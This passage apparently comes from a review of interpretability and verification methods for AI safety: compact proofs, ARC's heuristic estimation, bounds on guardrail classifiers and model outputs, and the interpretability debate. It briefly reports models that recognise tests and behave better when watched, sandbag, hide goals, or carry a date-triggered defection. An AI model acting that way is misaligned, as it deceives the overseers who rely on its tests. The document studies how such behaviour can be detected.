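These experiments date from 2024 and used very small networks, but the proof strategies extend to longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied the three-path proof to networks that find the largest of 20 numbers. Running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but the proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

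Larger models are much harder, partly because someone has to write a new proof for each type of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to avoid this in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that represents activations at many layers using one shared set of learned features. A general recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes, by following the error from layer to layer:

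$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is an upper bound on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer can multiply an existing error, and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If each layer adds 0.01 and can triple the existing error, the upper bound after ten layers is about 295. The real error may be tiny, but we can't prove that with this formula.

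The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The bounds were meaningful within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model, and the method is still incomplete for attention and layer normalisation. Much of the error in the MLP layers came from several features affecting the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The change should make proofs easier, though it has not yet produced a useful bound for a complete language model.

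Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a different way to handle unexplained detail. They hope to limit the influence of whatever an explanation discards as noise by adapting renormalisation, a framework physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect a system's large-scale behaviour. This is still a research agenda and has not yet produced bounds for trained networks.

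In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed as an open question whether verification of toy models can scale to the most advanced systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still finds a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees.

### From average accuracy to a safety property

Most of these proofs bound average accuracy, which is a weaker guarantee than a safety property. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states that a limit on the worst error also limits the average error, but not the other way round. The accuracy bound of 0.953 for finding the largest of four numbers leaves about 790,000 inputs on which a network might be wrong. The networks fail on only about 13,000 inputs on average, but the proof doesn't identify which ones. It also doesn't rule out that an adversary who chose inputs only from the unproved 4.7% could cause an error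 every time.

The same method can address a safety property if the verifier scores that property instead of accuracy. Suppose the network must never give an answer more than ten below the largest number. Each input scores 1 if the answer meets this requirement and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ equally likely inputs, a single violation lowers the average score to $1 - 1/N$, so to rule out violations the verifier has to prove that the average is above that, which is about 0.99999994 for the four-number task.

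It may be easier to prove such a property for part of the input set. Gross and colleagues' verifiers divide the inputs into groups and try to prove that the network is right on each group. If a group passes, the network is right on every input in it, even if those inputs become more common or an adversary selects them. For safety, the overall percentage of inputs that pass matters less than whether all the dangerous inputs do.

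A complete guarantee is possible on a small scale. For one of the $S_5$ networks, Wu and colleagues' verifier returned an accuracy bound of 100%, which proves that the network combines all 14,400 pairs of permutations correctly. Running the network on every pair would also have proved this, in about two seconds.

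## Estimates built from explanations no human reads

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case in everything its explanation leaves out, which is why many of the shorter compact proofs gave such loose bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has responded by seeking an estimate instead of a guaranteed bound and by dropping the requirement that people be able to read the explanation.

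The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the goal of building an algorithm that uses a network's weights and an explanation of the network to estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic output. The explanation is written in some formal language and may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

Christiano (2026) illustrates this with chess in *Returning to ARC*. The algorithm would never output a statement that a chess network is "not trying". But its estimate of the network's chance of winning a particular game should be lower if the network is playing badly on purpose, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying lead to winning.

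### A probability too small to sample

Suppose a network $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output, and a second program $C$ returns 1 if that output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the average of $C(M(x))$ over some distribution of inputs. If developers could estimate this average well, they could search for distributions that make it high and train the network to lower it. The obvious method, running the network on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, works only if catastrophes are common enough to show up in a feasible number of runs.

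Rare failures matter because they may become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until then. To catch this by testing, someone has to write an input that convinces the model that it is 2032, and the model may detect inconsistencies in fake newspaper articles. An estimator would need only a distribution in which a few inputs might be convincing, such as articles with randomly chosen names and details.

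ARC illustrates the possible saving with a program $C$ that gives 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

A rough estimate needs about a million samples for each condition, or three million in all, while direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$. A million samples contain only one example of each condition on average, so a careful analyst would want perhaps a hundred times as many, which is still far fewer than direct sampling needs.

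This method needs so few samples only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If they were slightly linked, so that all three held for one input in ten billion, the true probability would be a hundred million times the estimate. Three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the link, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

### Why ARC considers proof too strict

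A proof of independence would remove this risk, but the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of pi to be 0, because the digits seem to follow no pattern, but had not proved this as of 2024.

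ARC proposes to assume there is no structure until someone points some out. A heuristic explanation lists the structure found so far, and the estimate is the best guess given that list. In an image network, for example, one neuron may detect curves and pass its result to a later one. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out every combination of other neurons that might cancel the signal. With a heuristic explanation, the default assumption is that nothing cancels it, and the estimate changes if someone finds a neuron that does.

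ARC tried this on the maximum-of-four network, approximating the error terms that the compact proofs had bounded. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds did. However, the method gives up the most useful feature of compact proofs for safety, that a false explanation can only weaken the conclusion, so a false heuristic explanation can make a network look safer than it is.

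### Surprise accounting

If nobody reads an explanation, people need some other way to judge it. ARC proposes to measure how surprising the network's behaviour remains once the explanation is known, and to add the surprise of the explanation itself:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The first term counts the choices in the explanation that had to come out right. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the second term corresponds to how loose the proof's bound is.

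ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines the inputs in a tree of seven AND and OR gates, the bottom half does the same with another tree, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

| Structure pointed out so far | Surprise of the explanation | Predicted chance of "true" | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
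|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 "true" outputs carries one bit of surprise, like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the surprise of each output to $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.415 bits.

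The next pattern covers 15 pairs of matching places in the two halves and takes one bit per pair to describe. Where an input enters one half directly, it enters the other through a NOT gate, and deeper in the circuit the NOT gates match. The two halves therefore start with opposite values. If the AND and OR gates were random, about half of this opposition would disappear at each layer, leaving a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate. That raises the chance of "true" only slightly, so the pattern saves barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe it.

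It helps in the last step, where the explanation uses seven more bits to specify that each AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other. This makes the bottom half the negation of the top half, just as "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$" is the negation of "$x_1$ and $x_2$". One of the two halves is always true, so no surprise remains.

The final explanation doesn't need to be a proof, though it is in this case. The search can stop when the total surprise matches the effort that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied its negation into the bottom half and joined them with an OR, so there is no reason to expect an explanation that does better than 23 bits.

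This suggests that more detail is worth including in a description if it removes more surprise than it adds. A lookup table is a poor explanation of a network that has learned a general rule, but an acceptable one for memorised facts with no pattern.

### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting scores an explanation, but it doesn't specify how accurate the resulting estimates should be. In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as the standard to meet. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about any type of network $M$ with weights $\theta$. The network takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random part $x$, and the task is to estimate its average output over $x$ for a given $c$.

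The conjecture is that there is an estimator $G$ for each type of network, and an explanation $\pi$ for each set of weights, no longer than a constant times the number of weights. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

1. It takes at most on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$ times as long as one run of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no higher than sampling's:

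$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and its error must be no larger than the expected error from averaging the outputs of those runs.

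The context is included so that the explanation can't just list the answers. In ARC's first version of the principle, the network had only the input $x$, so there was only one average to estimate. The explanation could contain that number and the estimator could copy it, without any account of the network. With a random context of 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of a network. The estimator has to do well on average over contexts but not on every one, since some contexts might encode an extremely difficult computation that a fixed explanation could not account for in advance.

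A second example shows how structure can replace sampling. Suppose a network reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Only the first ten bits matter, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. An estimator given an explanation that only those ten bits matter can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it has to guess the rest and does slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle requires estimators only to match sampling.

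An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability $10^{-18}$, the error condition guarantees a useful estimate only when $1/\varepsilon^2$ is around $10^{18}$ or more, and the estimator may then take as long as sampling would. The safety case therefore depends on ARC's expectation that an estimator matching sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because training gives them structure.

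### Random networks with no samples

The clearest success so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of untrained MLPs with random weights over random Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. Their algorithm uses statistics called cumulants to track the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

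First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
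3. At each ReLU, approximate the function with a polynomial and calculate the cumulants of its output.
4. After the last layer, return the averages.

In the first layer, for instance, a neuron's weighted sum typically has average 0 and variance 2. After the ReLU, its average is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, which we can calculate without sampling. Later layers are harder because the activations are no longer Gaussian. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$ makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

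For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the best version of the algorithm reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough, and its advantage grows with the width.

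They tested it on ReLU networks of width 256. For the same number of arithmetic operations, its squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

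The method also did well on rare events, which motivated the research. In one test, the event was an output neuron's value exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error under 30%, even when the event's probability was around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event, so the estimate would be zero.

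These experiments test only half of the programme, because random weights have no learned structure to explain and so the estimator receives no explanation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list trained networks as a key open challenge. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling, possibly because the method's guarantees apply only before training begins. Even for random weights, they don't know how to match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the estimate must become ever more precise.

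### A contest on deeper networks

Later in 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the depth problem to outsiders. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entrants to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed budget of operations, using any method. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and its results did not support that expectation. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a post by AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC. One participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that a method tracking only the first two orders of cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling, and that adding higher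 orders did not make such methods competitive at this depth. Most of the top entrants published nothing, so the survey may have missed better methods.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues had conjectured that the error grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. $L/n$ is eight times higher for 32 layers of width 256 than for four layers of the same width, so the conjectured limit on the third-order error is 512 times higher. The organisers changed the second phase to 16 layers of width 1,024, which brings $L/n$ back to its four-layer value. They said they wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October, and AIcrowd provisionally scheduled a workshop on the contest for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

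Even tiny trained networks remain difficult. ARC has released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, according to a summary by the website 4o4-ai. Christiano is stricter, writing that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Hilton reported that, for small language models, sophisticated sampling still beat methods that used the model's internals.

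### Can anyone find the explanations?

An explanation is useless if it takes too long to find. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it. This algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

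Watching a network during training has a theoretical justification. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but an observer who recorded each piece of structure as training added it might still succeed.

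Whether this is practical is unknown, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, but he is much less confident that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. His main evidence is that mathematicians have reliably explained the patterns they discover. But people found those patterns by hand, and training produces far more complicated ones. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

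Winer also concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice for an estimator. He writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### An undefined word and an unguaranteed number

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can currently prove or refute the full principle. This gap is serious because ordinary sampling already meets the principle's conditions on time and error, so without the mechanistic condition the principle would only describe sampling.

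ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Winer's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on 100 random inputs out of $2^n$ possible inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would answer $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation links those inputs to the rest. Specific claims also don't depend on the definition, since anyone can measure whether a particular algorithm beats sampling.

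The remaining objection, and the one that matters most for safety, is that an estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. Winer describes an estimator for the balance between numbers up to $2^{30}$ with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. It checks some of the numbers and assumes that their results give no information about the others. He accepts that the estimator could perform terribly if this assumption were false, but replies that there would then be a reason for the failure, which someone could add to the explanation to correct the estimate.

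That reply doesn't help a developer who doesn't know that a reason is missing. ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, and under "train and explain" they would be accurate on average over training runs. But an average can hide a large error in a rare context, which is where a dangerous behaviour might be. An estimate of $10^{-18}$ is therefore not a sound abstraction, and it doesn't establish that the catastrophe never happens.

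The estimator also doesn't have to check that its explanation is true. ARC argues that some facts about a network, such as an unlucky choice of weights, may have no short proof, so the estimator has to rely on whatever observed the training. ARC suggests that adding a check would require multiplying the estimator's running time by the number of weights. For a four-layer network of width 256, that is a factor of about 330,000.

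## What has been guaranteed about language models

The compact proofs and estimates described so far mostly concern very small networks. Three works from 2026 prove results about real language models, the largest with 14 billion weights. They analyse the last step of a classifier, a tree of possible responses, and a Markov chain built from a model's output probabilities. These objects are simpler than the computation through the network's layers, which none of the three works follows.

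### The last step of a guardrail classifier

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that flags harmful text before it reaches a language model or a user. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three of them, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed how they handle toxic text. Each classifier uses all its transformer layers to turn a prompt into one vector $h$. A final step computes the score $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

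The researchers verified only this final step. They drew a box around the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts, which gives each coordinate a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The lowest value in the box before applying $\sigma$ is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ exceeds $\tau$, the classifier flags every vector in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates. No box met this condition, including the smaller boxes drawn around clusters of prompts.

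A failure could be a false alarm, because the lowest-scoring corner of a box may not correspond to any prompt, and the researchers had no way to turn a corner back into text. But when they ran the toxic prompts themselves through the classifiers, some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The single large box contains the vectors of all 10,000 prompts, so it was bound to fail, and ordinary testing would have revealed the same mistakes. Passing would not have guaranteed much for Llama either, because a box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained the vectors of only 23% of 100 new ones.

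Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-curve distributions to the vectors and calculated that the classifier would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold for BERT until the classifier caught all 100 toxic test prompts raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts. These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but they don't bound the error on real prompts, which follow those distributions only approximately, or on prompts an attacker has chosen.

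### The tree of possible responses

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its output probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower limit on the probability that the response to a fixed prompt is harmful. A separate checker, such as a list of forbidden words or another model, decides what counts as harmful. Once part of a response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so "the response is never harmful" is a safety property in the formal sense.

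A model's possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose a model has probability 0.001 of starting with a certain token and then probability 0.2 of writing a forbidden word. That branch alone makes the probability of harm at least 0.0002. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is always a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

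The researchers use the model's internals to decide where to search. They average the activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and take the difference as a direction. The search favours likely branches whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is meaningless, the search finds fewer harmful branches, so the limit is lower but still valid. Similarly, a false explanation lowers the limit that a compact proof gives but doesn't make it invalid.

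With a budget of 1,000 tokens and prompts about making an explosive, the search proved a probability of a harmful response of up to $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, and about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama 3.2 3B. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses. The checker in these experiments only looked for the names of three chemicals.

A lower limit is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but a safety case needs evidence that failures are rare. The only evidence for that was the statistical upper limits from sampling, which at 95% confidence were about 4% to 5% for Llama and 25% to 28% for Phi-4. All the limits apply to one prompt and one choice of sampling settings.

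### A Markov chain for each input

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, also build a tree of outputs, but they obtain limits in both directions. They treat the tree as a Markov chain, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is the sequence of tokens so far, and the model's own output probabilities determine the moves. The method drops tokens with a probability below 0.5% and very unlikely sequences, stops after 20 tokens, and keeps track of the total probability $u$ that it has left unexplored. If a completed output in the chain has some property with probability $p$, then for the model itself

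$$p \ \le\ P(\text{property}) \ \le\ p + u$$

PRISM, a standard model checker, calculates $p$. If the interval is too wide, the method explores the most important missing branches, much as counterexample-guided refinement splits merged states.

The first model tested was a four-layer GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part. Its plans should start with an operation that shapes the part, such as casting, and end with any finishing operations. After training on 15% of the possible parts, the model got every test plan right when it always chose the most likely token, but about 9% of its probability went to unexplored outputs. The share of test parts with at least a 90% chance of a correctly ordered plan rose from 25% with a tenth of the data to 97% with three tenths.

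For models trained on at least a tenth of the data, the chains contained no misordered plans. This doesn't prove that these models never misorder a plan, because the unexplored outputs might include misordered plans. Even for the model trained on the most data, the unexplored outputs had an average total probability of 2.6%, so the probability of misordering is at most 2.6% on average.

The second test used a model with 87 million weights that writes molecules as text. Its chains had 13,150 states on average, compared with fewer than 20 for the well-trained planning models, and each took about eight minutes to build. For 110 of 200 prompts, the method found no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, about two thirds of the probability assigned to completed outputs was on invalid ones.

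The chains grow quickly because every sequence gets its own state, whereas the automata described earlier merge sequences that the network treats alike. Each new input also needs a new chain. The weighted automaton derived from a one-layer transformer covers every string up to a cutoff length, but nobody has built one for a model of this size.

### How much of the network the guarantees use

| | Kezins and colleagues | Nazeri and colleagues | Spieker and colleagues |
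|---|---|---|---|
| Object analysed | Final step of a classifier | Part of the tree of responses to one prompt | Markov chain of outputs for one input |
| Property | The classifier flags every vector in a region | The response is harmful with at least a certain probability | The output meets a rule with a probability in a certain interval |
| Largest model | 8 billion weights | 14 billion | 87 million |
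| Internals used | The last vector | A direction that guides the search | None, only output probabilities |
| Not covered | The layers before the last step, and vectors outside the region | Other prompts, and any proof that harm is rare | Other inputs, and which unexplored outputs break the rule |

These methods can handle large models because they don't have to explain how the models work. Kezins and colleagues skip the earlier layers because errors in the usual bounds accumulate with depth until the bounds are uninformative. But the resulting guarantees are narrow in scope. Nazeri and colleagues need a new search for every prompt, whereas the compact proof for finding the largest of four numbers covers all 16.8 million inputs to a tiny network. An explanation of why a model refuses a type of request could in principle cover prompts that nobody has tried, but no one has yet turned such an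 explanation into a guarantee for a model this large.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim for explanations of that kind. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach and judges methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that resemble the problems it expects in more powerful ones. A method succeeds if it helps with the task, even if it leaves most of the network unexplained.

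The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests in order to intervene. They found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%.

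The team also drew on its own work with sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. Sparse autoencoders learn features like those in attribution graphs, and the team had measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed a model's activations. It was never clear what a given level of accuracy was good for. When researchers used the features to build classifiers for practical tasks, the classifiers mostly generalised no better than simpler ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) provides some support for simple tools. It presents probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, as a promising way to detect misuse without the delay and cost of having another model read the text.

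The main risk of this approach is that a method can stop working without warning when nobody knows why it works. The Sonnet result already raises this kind of question, because subtracting the direction might have caused the 8% if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour. The Google DeepMind team doubts this but says it is important to check, which takes some understanding of what the direction does. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if projects are continued or dropped based on a metric, researchers will abandon methods that reveal something true about a model but don't beat a simple baseline.

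The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In one study, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to discover it. The team also wants ambitious work to continue alongside other approaches. Similarly, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, would rely on large-scale adversarial testing to assess a model's risks today, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

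### Passing strict causal tests

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of understanding networks fully. Gao argues that some hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers, are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems may differ greatly from today's, and that a method is more likely to keep working on them if people know why it works.

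This position needs a way to measure understanding. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the proposed standard is that a circuit be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour under causal interventions. One strict test, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the behaviour persists. Gao concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to start with weaker ones.

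Gao's best evidence of progress comes from sparse models, which are trained to have very few connections. In them, about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for a behaviour roughly as complex as naming the indirect object, which took 26 heads of 64 channels each in GPT-2. The test was also slightly stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text. But these are new models built to be interpretable, and it isn't yet clear how well the approach will work on existing ones.

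Even a single answer about a model can be wrong if something elsewhere in the network overrides the mechanism it describes. Ruling this out seems to require more detail than a person can hold in mind, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's edge-case objection applies to whatever is left out. If an ambitious researcher settles for answers that are only more reliable, the goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the potential benefit justifies the attempt and that understanding a small model thoroughly could reveal patterns that make the next one easier to understand.

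### Debugging within a stated scope

Some researchers propose a goal closer to software debugging. They want to locate the mechanism behind a failure, change it, and prove that the change works and does no other damage on a stated set of inputs. They don't try to prove that a model never produces harmful output. Similarly, engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser handles memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. The equivalent for a language model might be a proof that one part of the network can't activate a certain feature on any input in the stated set.

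This approach tolerates several descriptions of the same behaviour, provided that each is correct for every input in its scope.

It is hard to find a scope that is both manageable and useful. If the scope is small enough, one can run every input, as with the 1,280 prompts for the circuit that closes quotation marks. If it is large, current verifiers can't handle it, and an attacker can look for inputs just outside it. In the guardrail experiments, nobody could write down the set of all toxic prompts, so Kezins and colleagues had to define it by examples, and for Llama most new examples fell outside the box.

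Supporters reply that engineers could redesign the parts of a transformer that are hardest to verify, especially attention. They also expect proofs about a network's structure to cover more inputs than anyone could test. The certified circuits for image networks are a small-scale example, though widening their scope made them grow to nearly the whole network. The 2026 guarantees for language models have stated scopes, but none identifies a mechanism that an engineer could repair.

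### One description or many partial ones

A single short description of a whole language model looks unlikely, because the model performs an enormous number of tasks and even one task may involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks such as naming the indirect object into variants, searched for a circuit on each variant, and tested it on the others. Fewer than half of the pairs of circuit and variant passed.

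Several circuits can also perform the same task on the same inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that circuits with little overlap can each be faithful to the same behaviour in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of this in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so the problem isn't confined to toy networks.

A collection of partial descriptions is more realistic, and there is some theory about how to build one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes dividing a network into parts that make the combined explanation shorter while keeping it faithful. So far it covers only this division and leaves validating each part's description to other work.

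For a safety property, the parts have to satisfy a further condition. Suppose researchers have described $k$ mechanisms that can cause some harmful behaviour. Let $B(x)$ mean that the behaviour occurs on input $x$, and $A_i(x)$ that mechanism $i$ is active. Proving that none of the mechanisms is ever active rules out the behaviour only if

$$B(x) \ \Rightarrow\ A_1(x) \lor \dots \lor A_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in scope}$$

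The described mechanisms must be the only routes to the behaviour. This is a claim about the whole network, including the parts nobody has described. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from "a circuit exists" to "this is the circuit" as a common gap between what interpretability studies imply and what their evidence supports.

### Looking for other routes

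Backup components, like those in the GPT-2 circuit that identifies indirect objects, make this condition hard to test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that circuit's eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29.

A backup component can be undetectable until the main component fails. Suppose the output is $y = a + b + n$, where the main component gives $a = 1$, the backup gives $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, and $n$ is always zero. In the intact network, $b$ and $n$ are both zero, removing either leaves $y$ unchanged, and a small change to $b$ affects $y$ exactly as the same change to $n$ would. The backup behaves differently from $n$ only after $a$ is removed, when $b$ rises to 1 and keeps $y$ unchanged. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based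 on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing only that component can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component.

One way to find backup heads is to measure the effect of removing each component twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and look for components whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to the circuit reduced a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the analyst has to know the main heads already. Removing other sets of three heads with a similar effect on the output produced rankings no better than chance.

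Another check is to remove a circuit and search for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits for animacy (whether a noun refers to something living). In all four models tested, the search found almost nothing to replace them. The paper notes that the search could have missed a replacement that is spread over many connections or appears only on other kinds of text.

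Searches like these can find another route but can't prove that none exists. A proof would need a bound on everything outside the described mechanisms, like the bound on the remainder discussed earlier. Nobody has calculated a useful bound of this kind for a whole language model.

Engineers can sometimes create a single route by design. If software sends every request through a guardrail classifier and blocks whatever the classifier flags, no request can reach the language model any other way. Checking this is an ordinary software problem. The guarantee then depends on the classifier catching every harmful request, and all three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues examined missed some.
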